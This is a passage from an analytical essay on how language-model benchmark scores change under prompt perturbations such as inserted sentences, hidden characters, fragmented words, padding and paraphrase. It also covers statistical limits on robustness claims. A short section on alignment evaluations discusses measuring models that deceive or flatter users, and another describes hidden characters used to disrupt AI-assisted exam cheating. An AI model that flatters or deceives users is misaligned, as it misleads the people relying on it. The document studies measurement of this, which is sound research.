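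Fitting the line without the baseline makes the prediction more accurate for every model. This requires testing at least two perturbation sizes, because with only one, the baseline is needed as the second point. The prediction still fails for gemma-2-9b-it, whose score declined steadily up to $N$ sentences and then fell from 56% to 32%.

Part of the decline may also come from correct behaviour. Sentences from other problems can contain pronouns, and inserting "She gives half of them to her neighbour" into the baker's problem means that 27 is no longer clearly the right answer. The more sentences Sun and colleagues inserted, the more likely they were to include one like this. They excluded only the final sentence of each source problem, which usually contains its question.

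### Abrupt curves

*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) had five models play a doctor who questions a patient and then makes a diagnosis. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus. Claude Opus 4.5 played the patient from a script. The patient could be difficult in five ways, each with a moderate and an extreme level, and every model diagnosed the same 85 cases under each condition.

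The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a cooperative patient, averaged over the five models. The predictions treat the extreme level as twice the moderate one.

| The patient's behaviour | Moderate level (points) | Prediction for extreme level (points) | Measured at extreme level (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear expression | +0.7 | +1.4 | +2.4 |
| Misunderstanding or denying the illness | −5.9 | −11.8 | −10.3 |
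| Contradicting or inventing symptoms | −3.1 | −6.2 | −22.4 |
| Withholding information | −2.8 | −5.6 | −9.9 |
| Impatience or dominance | −6.6 | −13.2 | −8.2 |

Contradictions were the third most damaging of the five patient behaviours at the moderate level but by far the most damaging at the extreme level. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.6% both with a cooperative patient and with one that occasionally contradicted itself, but fell to 55.3% when the patient invented symptoms. The order of the models also changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro led by 8 points with a cooperative patient but fell behind GPT-5.4 when the patient invented symptoms.

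The two levels may be different kinds of perturbation rather than two sizes of the same one, which could explain the jump. Occasional contradictions add confusion, whereas invented symptoms can consistently point to the wrong disease. Invented symptoms also change the evidence, so even a perfect doctor would sometimes be wrong. With 85 cases, one diagnosis is worth 1.2 points, so the small effects at the moderate level are also uncertain.

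Scores also fell abruptly when the perturbation grew in more uniform steps. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every character of a GSM8K problem. They developed the method to discourage cheating in online exams. The student sees a normal question, but a language model given a copy also receives the hidden characters.

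Qwen3-30B, running in its reasoning mode, scored 95.6% on clean problems, 57.5% with one hidden character, 7.0% with two and 2.2% with three. A line through the first two results predicts 19% for two characters, about 12 points too high, and a negative score for three. DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell far more slowly, from 94.4% on clean problems to 88.5% with one character and 70.6% with three. A line through its first two results predicts 76.7% for three characters, about six points too high.

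Adding even one hidden character per visible character is a large perturbation, because it doubles the length of the text. That gives a size of one third on Golsefid's character measure. The experiment has no results for sizes between zero and one third, so Qwen3-30B's score might decline steadily in that range, or it might stay near 95% and then drop. An evaluator who tested only a few stray characters would learn very little about which of these happens.

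Deleting words can make accuracy fall even more steeply. To test whether terse prompts save money, *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) removed one class of word after another from questions. The table shows the accuracy of two OpenAI models on GSM8K. The paper calls the newer one GPT-5.4, although its list of versions gives a GPT-5 release from August 2025.

| Level | What remains of the question | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) |
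|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything | 89.8 | 90.8 |
| 1 | Everything except articles, prepositions and similar words | 74.4 | 82.8 |
| 2 | Nouns, verbs and numbers | 22.1 | 41.5 |
| 3 | Nouns and numbers | 5.8 | 18.9 |
| 4 | The first 15 tokens of level 3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

If every level lowered accuracy as much as the first, GPT-4o would score 44% at level 3 and GPT-5.4 would score 67%. Both predictions are far too high. But the comparison is unfair because the deletions can remove information needed to answer the problem. At level 3, the baker's problem becomes roughly "baker 6 trays 12 rolls 45 rolls rolls", and nobody could tell from this that she sold 45 of them. Even level 1 removes "each", so the trays might hold 12 rolls in total. Such deletions exceed $R^*$, the size of the smallest change that alters the correct answer, so the original answer key no longer applies.

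Adeyemi and colleagues also shortened the permitted reply at each level, from 400 tokens at level 0 to 150 at level 3 and 20 at level 4. Twenty tokens leave hardly any room for a worked solution, so even a model that understood the question would score much lower at level 4 than at level 3.

Some of their baselines are too low to be useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.2% on the complete problems and 41.2% on the same problems without articles and prepositions. When a different system prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a clearly marked answer, the same model got 97.1% of the complete problems right. The 36.2% therefore reflects the prompt and the grading more than the model's arithmetic, and a slope measured from it has no clear meaning.

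Small perturbations may cause no loss before an abrupt drop, as with Claude Opus 4.6 and the contradictory patient. They may also cause a clear loss that is much smaller than the drop that follows, as with GPT-4o and the deleted words. In both cases, extrapolating from the smaller perturbation would have underestimated the drop.

### Curves that fall and then recover

Larger perturbations do not always hurt performance more. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces within words, an error that often occurs when software extracts text from scanned pages or PDFs. The fragmentation rate is the share of possible places that receive a space. The word "cat" has two such places, so "c at" has a rate of one half. They tested eleven rates, from 0 (clean text) to 1 (a space between all adjacent characters in each word).

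In the main task, a model received a document and a copy with some lines missing, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were legal contracts, proposed code changes from GitHub, and collections of 80 worked arithmetic problems, with 100 documents of each type. Tong and colleagues scored the lists with the F1 measure, which penalises both overlooked lines and false alarms. In a second task, the models had to find added lines.

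Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku did worst at intermediate rates and partly recovered as the rate approached 1. On the missing-lines task, GPT-5.2 had the shallowest dip and Claude 4.5 Haiku the deepest. The dip was usually much smaller when the models looked for added lines, but on the arithmetic documents Claude 4.5 Haiku's score still fell from about 0.95 to 0.75 and then rose back.

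On the code changes, all three models improved at first. Programmers often run words together, as in "getUserByEmail", and a few added spaces may break these names into more readable pieces. Extrapolating from small perturbations would therefore have predicted further gains at larger ones, where the scores actually fell.

The recovery appeared in three of the six model families that Tong and colleagues tested. Among the others, Grok-4.1-Fast's performance mostly declined as the rate rose, Qwen3-Plus had irregular curves, and DeepSeek-V3 did poorly throughout and often produced invalid output on heavily fragmented text.

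They explain the dip by saying that the model can compare the documents word by word or character by character, but that neither method works well at intermediate fragmentation rates. Most tokens in ordinary text are whole words or large parts of words, and at low rates most of these survive, so the model can compare words. At a rate of 1, nearly every token is a single character, so the model can compare characters. In between, some words are whole and others are split into irregular pieces.

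Several follow-up experiments bear on this explanation:

- Giving Gemini 3.0 Flash three solved examples didn't remove the dip on legal documents. Tong and colleagues conclude that the problem lies below the level of the instructions. The result is also what we would expect if the model simply can't read such text, for whatever reason.
- Doubling the spaces between words, or adding tabs there, had hardly any effect. This is good evidence that the damage comes from breaking up words and not from extra white space in general.
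- Placing at most one space in each word, always after its first character, greatly reduced the dip in ordinary text and steadily improved performance on code. Tong and colleagues take this to show that irregularity matters and the amount of fragmentation doesn't. But their regular version also inserts far fewer spaces. The word "agreement" has eight possible places and receives one space at most, so the text never comes close to full fragmentation.
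- The variety of tokens in a document first rose and then fell with the fragmentation rate, but it peaked before the models reached their lowest scores. This fits the explanation only loosely. They had expected the two to nearly coincide, and they calculated the variety with one OpenAI tokenizer, although Google and Anthropic use their own.

The scoring could contribute to the dip, because a model has to reproduce each missing line exactly, and irregular spaces are harder to copy than regular ones. But Tong and colleagues report that most of the fall came from lines the models failed to detect. They also tested the models on 500 GSM8K problems, which have numerical answers and require no copying. Gemini 3.0 Flash still showed a clear dip and recovery, while the other two models stayed near their maximum at every rate.

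Zhuo, Ning and colleagues found a similar reversal and tested its cause more directly. When they used the letter "A" instead of hidden characters, Qwen3-30B scored only 3.2% with one "A" after every character, much lower than with two. The tokenizer often merged a single "A" with its neighbours into one token, and when they forced it to treat every character separately, the reversal disappeared. They also showed that single-character tokens alone do little harm to large models. Qwen3-32B scored 93.0% on clean problems split this way, compared with 95.6% normally. These results support the idea that tokenization can make a smaller perturbation worse than a larger one, though for a different model and a different kind of noise.

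Changes of tone can also have irregular effects. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), four of seven models lost more accuracy as prompts became more toxic, but the other three did not.

For text with broken words, the worst results lie between the clean prompt and the strongest perturbation. An evaluator who tests only those two points, a common shortcut when time is short, would be wrong to assume that everything in between scores at least as well as the worse of the two. Testing small perturbations doesn't help much either, because scores can fall at first, as on legal documents, or rise, as on code, and neither trend indicates where the curve will turn.

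### The same change can give different curves

How scores change as a perturbation grows depends on the model as well as the perturbation, so an evaluator can't assume that one model's curve will hold for another. As the number of hidden characters increased, DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell gradually, while Qwen3-30B's fell abruptly. With more spaces inside arithmetic problems, GPT-5.2's score stayed flat, while Gemini 3.0 Flash's dipped and recovered.

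The effect of a larger perturbation depends just as much on the task. Sun and colleagues also inserted sentences with numbers into AIME25, a set of competition problems. With one inserted sentence, o3 lost 1.7 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on AIME25, so its local robustness score would have been about the same on both. With $2N$ sentences, it lost 3.5 points on GSM8K and 8.0 on AIME25. Part of the difference may be chance, because AIME25 has only 30 problems, and $2N$ may also be a larger number of sentences there.

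Prompt length can also change the curve, even if the perturbation rate stays the same. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues put background text of three different lengths before each problem. Qwen3-30B scored about 96% on clean text with or without this background. With one hidden character after every character, it scored 57.5% without background text and 22.3% with the longest version, so a test on short prompts alone would have underestimated the loss.

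An instruction can also change how accuracy falls as the perturbation grows. When Zhuo, Ning and colleagues told the model to remove the noise first, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 72.8% with one hidden character, but only from 7.0% to 10.0% with two. A robustness score measured with one hidden character would therefore have overstated the instruction's benefit with two.

The shape of the curve also depends on how the evaluator spaces the levels. Sun and colleagues describe most of their curves as roughly linear, but they plot their five levels at equal distances. If a problem has four sentences, the step from one to two adds one sentence and the step from $N$ to $2N$ adds four, so a curve that is straight when plotted by level would bend if plotted by number of sentences. For o3 on GSM8K with numbers, the first sentence lowers the score by 1.7 points and the last four together lower it by 0.5.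 In the studies by Golsefid, Luo and colleagues, and Adeyemi and colleagues, the levels are only ranks, so an abrupt drop may just mean that one level is much stronger than the one before.

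## Whether robustness to one kind of change predicts robustness to another

When prompts change a lot in practice, they seldom change in only one way. The hurried user who types "6x12 rolls sold 45 left?" shortens the baker's problem, drops its grammar, replaces words with a symbol and leaves out the template. No amount of typing noise or paraphrasing alone would produce that prompt. An evaluator with a robustness score for one perturbation family therefore usually needs to extrapolate to other families, or mixtures of them, as well as to larger changes.

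Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions altered by pairs of perturbations. Most pairs lowered accuracy further than single perturbations did, some by as much as 45%, and the outcome depended on which perturbation was applied first. An evaluator who had measured every family of perturbations separately therefore couldn't simply add up the losses to predict the effect of a combination.

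Extrapolating from one family of prompt changes to another requires at least that models whose scores drop a lot under one family also tend to drop a lot under the other. Several studies publish separate results for each model and family, so we can check this.

### Four families on the same eight models

Romanou and colleagues sort their perturbations into four groups. Word-level noise includes typing errors, deleted function words and misplaced spaces. Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or newlines at each end of the prompt. Added context gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement of the question. Paraphrases change the vocabulary, the syntax or both.

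The table shows how many percentage points each model lost between the baseline prompt and the most damaging perturbation in each group. The figures are averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompts.

| Model | Baseline accuracy (%) | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
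| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding lowered these models' scores by 8.8 points on average, and paraphrasing by only 1.1. Yet padding adds ten characters, which in a 500-character question gives a size of 0.01 on Golsefid's character measure, while a paraphrase can rewrite most of the text. Part of the difference may come from the researchers' use of GPT-4o to write the paraphrases, which they say may standardise the language and so make questions easier. Both Llama 3.1 models did better on the paraphrases than on the original questions.

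The loss of 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B matches the paper's headline figure of about 21%. Quotation marks caused this loss, cutting the model's accuracy to 21.9%, roughly what random guessing would achieve. When the prompt also included solved examples, accuracy with quotation marks was 10.7%, well below chance on questions with four or five options. Many of the model's replies probably contained no answer that the grading program could read, so the loss may reflect badly formatted answers more than lost knowledge.

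From these averages, we calculated how closely the losses in each pair of groups correlate across the eight models.

| Pair of groups | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Padding and added context | 0.62 |
| Word-level noise and paraphrase | 0.45 |
| Word-level noise and added context | 0.42 |
| Word-level noise and padding | 0.37 |
| Added context and paraphrase | −0.07 |
| Padding and paraphrase | −0.53 |

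None of these correlations is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which with only eight models requires a correlation above about 0.71 or below about −0.71. The highest, 0.62 between padding and added context, falls to −0.19 without Llama 3.1 8B.

Paraphrase results would have been a poor guide for choosing the model least sensitive to padding. GPT-5 lost the most under paraphrasing and the least under padding. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B lost almost the same amount under paraphrasing, but Qwen3-8B lost three times as much under padding. GPT-5's loss under paraphrasing is uncertain, with a 95% interval over the six benchmarks of 0.7 to 12.4 points.

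Even the sign of a correlation can change with the benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues also ran a smaller set of 12 perturbations on three of the six benchmarks and added three small models from the Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. Across those 11 models, the correlation between word-level noise and padding was −0.81, compared with 0.37 in the main results. Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model, for example, lost 2.8 points to word-level noise but 17.7 to padding. The result relies heavily on a few models, and GPT-5 alone has a large influence, so we wouldn't conclude that robustness to word-level noise makes a model worse at handling padding, but the result doesn't support predicting one from the other either.

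Closely related changes may predict each other somewhat better. In the main results, the accuracy losses from typing errors and from deleted function words have a correlation of 0.68, or 0.43 without Claude Opus 4.5. However, changes in the same family do not always predict each other well. Quotation marks and spaces are both padding, but the correlation between their effects is only 0.27. Adding quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 16.5 points, while adding the same number of spaces left it unchanged.

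The task also affects which family of changes lowers scores more. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, word-level noise lowered Qwen3-32B's scores slightly more than padding did. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level noise lowered its score from 37.2% to 0.9%, while padding lowered it by 6.5 points. The models tended to copy broken words from the prompt into their programs, which then failed to run. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, padding lowered its score by 44.6 points and word-level noise by 14.9.

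### Separating difficult items from sensitive ones

To include flips that cancel in the average accuracy, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the grades into a part due to the items and a part due to wording. If $p_i$ is the share of prompt variants under which the model gets item $i$ right, the split is

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_i(p_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)$$

$Y$ is the grade, 0 or 1, on a randomly chosen item and variant. The term $\text{Var}_i(p_i)$ is large when the model always solves some items and never solves others. The sum is large when the model solves the same item under some wordings but not others. The sum equals the PromptSensiScore of Zhuo and colleagues multiplied by $(K-1)/(2K)$, where $K$ is the number of variants.

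In the earlier example of ten items and two templates, $p_i$ is 1 for the six items that are always right and 0.5 for the four that flip, so the item part is 0.06 and the wording part is 0.10. Romanou and colleagues define the brittleness score as the wording part divided by the total, which here is 0.10/0.16, or 62.5%.

By this measure, wording accounted for about half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. On MMLU and GPQA, it accounted for more than half. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models have become so similar in knowledge on these benchmarks that they now differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. Guessing seems at least as good an explanation for GPQA, whose questions are very hard, because a model that doesn't know the answer can easily change its guess when the wording changes.

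The score is a share, so it doesn't measure how much instability there is. A model that always solves 99 of 100 items and solves the last one under half the wordings has a brittleness score of about 50%, although its answers are almost perfectly stable. The score also pools all the perturbations, so two models can both score 50% when one is sensitive only to padding and the other only to typing errors.

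How much the ranking of models shifts also depends on the kind of change. When Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after a single perturbation, the order changed in 63% of cases. In prompts without solved examples, the average rank correlation ranged from 0.91 for spaces around punctuation to 0.63 for newlines at the ends of the prompt. The newlines barely affected the average accuracy of most models, but they lowered that of Llama 3.1 70B by 8.1 points.

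The 63% includes any change in the order, even two adjacent models with nearly equal scores swapping places. The order is steadier when scores are averaged over the six benchmarks: 6 of the 15 perturbations change it, and each swaps only two adjacent models. Testing a few wordings on one benchmark therefore gives an evaluator weaker grounds for ranking models under other perturbations than averaging over several benchmarks does.

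### Synonyms and sentence structure

Paraphrases change both vocabulary and sentence structure. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested the two separately on 23 models ranging from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. For the vocabulary test, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms. For the structure test, a parser identified the parts of each sentence, and Llama then rearranged them, for instance by turning an active sentence into a passive one.

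They used MMLU, the reading-comprehension test SQuAD, and AMEGA, a set of open-ended clinical questions. We calculated the correlations in the table from their results for each model.

| Benchmark | Average loss from synonyms | Average loss from syntax | Correlation across 23 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy in %) | 7.7 | 1.6 | 0.79 |
| SQuAD (F1, out of 100) | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.17 |
| AMEGA (out of 50) | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

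Replacing words with synonyms lowered nearly every model's scores on every benchmark. Changing the syntax had smaller and less consistent effects, and five models did slightly better on AMEGA with the rearranged sentences. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on abstract grammatical structure.

An example in the paper suggests another possible explanation for the loss on MMLU. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the synonym test changed the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and another option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". These are names of theories, so replacing their words removes part of what a student would have to recognise. The model had instructions to keep specialist terms, but it evidently didn't always follow them. The syntax test didn't change the answer options in this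 example, so it was also a milder change.

The correlation of 0.79 on MMLU comes almost entirely from three very weak models and falls to 0.20 without them, so it is poor evidence that robustness to one kind of change predicts robustness to another. Gemma 3 270M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B scored between 13% and 39% on the original questions, at most 14 points above the 25% expected from guessing. They had little accuracy to lose, so neither kind of change lowered their scores much.

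The guessing floor also helps explain why larger models lost more points than smaller ones when words in MMLU were replaced with synonyms. A model that scores 86% can lose more points before reaching that floor than one that scores 30%. Kostić and colleagues take the correlation of 0.84 between size and loss as evidence that greater size can make a model more fragile. But as a share of accuracy above guessing, Qwen3-235B lost about 16% and Qwen3-4B about 24%, so the larger model was more robust on that scale.

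Robustness to synonyms on one task also did not predict robustness to synonyms on another. Across the 23 models, the losses from synonyms on MMLU and SQuAD have a correlation of −0.10. Leaving out the three weakest models on MMLU hardly changes the correlation.

Changes from the same family can also have very different effects. Romanou and colleagues tested a vocabulary-only paraphrase, which lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points on average, slightly less than a syntax-only one. Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.8 points to their vocabulary paraphrases over six benchmarks, but 9.3 points on MMLU to the synonyms of Kostić and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B gained 2.7 points in one study and lost 8.1 in the other. Both studies included MMLU, so the gap probably has more to do with how each group chose its substitutes than with the difference in benchmarks.

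### One polite, random or toxic word

*Prompt PerturbAItions* gives the clearest case of one kind of change predicting another. It appended a single word to each of 900 questions from ARC-Easy, GSM8K and MMLU. The word was polite ("kindly"), random ("giraffe") or insulting, and a program that scores toxicity graded the insults. The additions are all about the same size, so they differ mostly in kind.

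Random words lowered the average accuracy of all seven models, by between 1.1 points (Llama 3.2 1B) and 13.2 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Polite words lowered accuracy less on average, and two models' accuracy rose slightly, though not significantly. In six of the seven models, a random word lowered accuracy more than a mildly insulting one, so accuracy can fall without an unpleasant tone.

The losses from random words and from the most toxic words have a correlation of 0.98. If we divide each loss by the model's baseline accuracy, the correlation is still 0.90. The losses from polite words are almost uncorrelated with either (−0.09 with random words and 0.03 with the most toxic ones). Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 0.9 points with polite words but lost 13.2 with random words and 12.1 with the most toxic ones.

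A plausible reason is that "giraffe" and a swear word are both out of place at the end of a school science question, while "kindly" is not. If so, whether the final word is unexpected matters more than whether it is random or toxic. The study's measurements inside three small open models are consistent with this explanation. On ARC-Easy, the internal features that varied most with the wording became 155% more active with random words and 163% more active with highly toxic ones, compared with 108% for polite words.

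The correlation is probably a little too high, because both losses use the same baseline. If a model did well on the unaltered questions by chance, both losses would look larger. With 900 questions, that error would usually be under two points. This is too small to explain a correlation of 0.98 across losses that range over more than ten points.

The answer format is a more serious limit, because the main test allowed each model to write only one token, even for arithmetic problems that normally require several steps. When models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant. Random and toxic words may therefore do similar damage mainly because both disrupt the first token of the reply. If so, the similarity would help little in predicting results in ordinary use.

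### Does skill at the task explain robustness?

If one factor mainly determined robustness to every family of changes, an evaluator could measure that factor once and use it to predict the effect of untested changes. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, propose that this factor is how well the model does the task. If a question is easy for a model, the model should answer it correctly however the evaluator asks it.

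They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from IMDB, where the model decides whether a film review is positive, to the graduate-level questions of GPQA. Each question appeared in 24 configurations, which combined two paraphrased templates, two numbers of solved examples, three noise conditions and two temperatures. One noise condition replaced spaces with another character, and a second put random strings of 70 characters around the prompt. A question counted as robust only if the model gave the same answer in all 24.

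Across all model-dataset pairs, average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On IMDB, where accuracy was 95–97%, models gave fully consistent answers to 81–94% of questions. Accuracy and consistency were both much lower on difficult datasets. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness will mostly improve as models do, without separate work on it, and that researchers could spend less effort measuring it.

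High accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this result. At 97% accuracy, if every wrong answer were on a different question, $24 \times 3\% = 72\%$ of the questions would have a wrong answer and only 28% would be fully consistent. The models were far more consistent than that because they repeatedly got the same questions wrong.

The comparison with chance is less informative. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculate how consistent a model would be if it had the same chance of success on every question in every configuration. For 97% accuracy, that is $0.97^{24}$, or about 48%. But questions differ in difficulty, which concentrates errors on the hard ones. A model that gave the same wrong answers to 3% of the questions in every configuration, and answered the rest correctly, would be 100% consistent. Exceeding 48% therefore mainly shows that some questions are harder than others.

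The 92.4% also mostly reflects differences between easy and hard datasets. From the accuracies that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues publish, we calculate that about 87% of the variation in accuracy is between datasets and only about 13% is between models on the same dataset. Their result is good evidence that a model will be more consistent on film reviews than on graduate-level science. It is much weaker evidence about which of two models will be more consistent on the same benchmark, which evaluators more often want to know. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed in accuracy by only one percentage point, but gpt-oss-120b was consistent on 78% of the questions and gpt-oss-20b on 56%.

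Very low scores can also reverse the relationship between performance and robustness. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues draw on ToRR, an earlier benchmark in which models answer questions about tables. On WikiTableQuestions, where most of the 14 models scored above 80%, performance and robustness have a correlation of 0.98. On the harder FinQA, which covers financial reports, the correlation is −0.11. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest performance there, 4%, but the highest robustness, 0.63, because a model that nearly always fails has few results to change. Leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.61.

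The paper also suggests that different perturbations are largely equivalent sources of noise, which would justify using robustness to one family of perturbations to predict robustness to another. The evidence is an analysis of variance, which found that each choice of template, noise, examples or temperature had only a minor effect on accuracy. But this analysis compares averages, and two settings can produce the same average accuracy while affecting different models or questions. A direct test would calculate consistency separately for each family and check whether the same models do well in all of them.

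Romanou and colleagues found that the choice of perturbation matters, at least for their models. Their disagreement with Ashury-Tahan and colleagues may be partly due to model size. Romanou and colleagues saw the largest losses from padding in models with about 8 billion parameters, and most of the models that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested were much larger. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also always included two or four solved examples, which show the model what kind of answer to give, although such examples didn't stop quotation marks from lowering the scores of the small models that Romanou and colleagues tested.

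In the eight-model table, baseline accuracy does not reliably predict how much a model loses from padding or paraphrasing. As expected, more accurate models tended to lose less from padding, with a correlation of −0.67, but this shrinks to −0.11 without Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation with the loss from paraphrasing is 0.23, so the more accurate models lost slightly more, if anything.

One experiment with a single model fits the skill explanation better. When Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step, its error rate on unaltered questions fell from 8.0% to 7.0%, and the accuracy it lost to three kinds of word-level noise fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The first fell by about an eighth and the second by about a seventh, which is what we would expect if better performance and better robustness came from the same source. The effect was small, and the experiment covers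 only one family of perturbations.

Even if a common factor exists, it supports only limited predictions unless it is very strong. Suppose that the losses under two families of prompt changes each correlate at 0.7 with that factor and have nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other would be $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$, so one would explain only 24% of the variation in the other. The evaluator would also need to know how severe the new family is, because a correlation doesn't give the size of the loss. A model that loses one point under paraphrasing might lose nine under padding.

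High accuracy can also hide a weakness that a new family of changes exposes, as strong conflicting instructions did for o4-mini in Golsefid's study. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested only light, meaning-preserving changes and say that their conclusions may not extend to adversarial attacks or to changes that alter the meaning. If a model is nearly perfect on a task, their result is a reasonable basis for expecting stability under other mild changes, but a weak one for severe changes.

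Researchers working on image classifiers had a similar debate some years earlier. They often tested robustness by adding blur, noise or artificial fog to photographs. Around 2020, tests of large numbers of classifiers on newly collected photographs showed that robustness to these artificial corruptions often carried over poorly to natural differences between photographs. Accuracy on the ordinary test images predicted performance on the new photographs much better. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of images, which brought gains beyond what that accuracy predicted. Images differ enough from prompts that this is only a precedent, but it is a reason not to choose a perturbation family just because a program can generate it easily.

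### Evaluations of unwanted behaviour

The same problem affects alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended, for example whether it is honest or flatters the user. The routers tested by Huot and colleagues showed no sign of responding more to supposedly deeper changes, so changing a scenario's tone or framing may not affect such behaviour more than changing its punctuation, even though that seems natural to expect. Testing this for honesty or flattery requires more scenarios than evaluators might expect.

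Each scenario takes effort to write, and a judge model or a person usually has to assess the replies. An evaluator may therefore write two scenarios and reword each many times. Suppose that a model behaves badly half the time, and the evaluator collects ten replies to each original scenario and four to each reworded one. For any one rewording, the rate of bad behaviour would have to change by about 41 percentage points before the evaluator could distinguish the change from chance. If the evaluator tests ten models on 20 rewordings, about ten of the 200 comparisons will look significant at the 5% level even if wording has no effect.

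More replies per prompt would reduce this noise, but they wouldn't make up for having only two scenarios. Suppose that, after thousands of replies, a hypothetical framing raises the rate of flattery by 30 points in one scenario and lowers it by 10 in the other. The average effect is a rise of 10 points, but the standard 95% interval for the average effect across scenarios of this kind extends about 254 points on either side, which is more than the whole scale. With 30 scenarios and the same amount of variation, it would extend about 11 points. Whether or not a trend appears across two or three scenarios is therefore very weak evidence about whether deeper changes matter.

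Floor and ceiling effects also complicate comparisons between models. If a model never deceives the user in the original scenario, rewording can raise its deception rate but not lower it, and the reverse is true of a model that always deceives. Differences in average change between models therefore partly reflect their original scores, as with the weakest models on MMLU.

Reframing a scenario can also change what counts as good behaviour. A user who asks for the strongest case in favour of a bad business plan may want to hear only the arguments for it, while one who asks for an honest opinion of it should get criticism. A model that praises the plan only in the first case has responded correctly to two different requests. An evaluator who counts the difference as a lack of robustness makes the same mistake as one who changes the numbers in an arithmetic problem but keeps the old answer key.

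## Predicting from samples of prompts, and testing the prediction

A model's results near the baseline prompt don't reliably predict how it will handle a new prompt, and neither do its results in another perturbation family. An evaluator can instead define the whole set of prompts of interest, test the model on a random sample of them, and use the results to estimate its performance on the rest. This method needs no Lipschitz constant or other smoothness assumption, because a large random sample contains good and bad prompts in roughly the proportions in which they occur in the whole set.

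### Defining a prompt population

A prompt population consists of a set of prompts and the probability of drawing each one. For the baker's problem, it could be all the paraphrases a language model would write when given a fixed instruction, or all the ways students typed the problem last year. The evaluator can generate as many paraphrases as necessary, while the students' prompts are closer to real use but limited in number. Five rewordings that an evaluator made up aren't a random sample from either population.

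Researchers often leave the population of prompts undefined. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which covers psychological research with language models, many findings should be limited to the exact wording tested, because researchers rarely check other versions. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) does define a population, treating its three types of prompt as a sample from the strategies people commonly use. But three is a very small sample for estimating how much results vary. Even if the three were random draws from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from about half the estimate to about six times it.

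Adding questions to the benchmark doesn't solve this, because in Messing's variance formula, only adding wordings reduces the uncertainty due to wording.

### Sixty paraphrases without a failure

*Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language model systems, describes the usual procedure. The evaluator draws prompts independently from a stated distribution, counts the successes, and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval, a range for the true success rate.

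Suppose an evaluator draws 60 paraphrases of the baker's problem, runs each once, and gets 60 correct answers. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of this result is $(1-q)^{60}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $q$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most about 5% of such paraphrases. The more common two-sided interval has an upper end of about 6%. Five paraphrases without a failure would give a limit of 45%, and about 300 without a failure would give a limit of 1%. One failure in 60 would give a limit of 7.7%.

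The calculation requires independent draws. If the generator had produced six different paraphrases and ten trivial variations of each, the evaluator might effectively have only six results, and the limit would be 39%.

The evaluator must also choose what to test before seeing the results. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) selects one prompt from several candidates, so it divides the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. With ten candidate templates, an evaluator who picks one that had no failures in 60 tests should report an upper limit on the failure rate of 8.5% instead of 4.9%.

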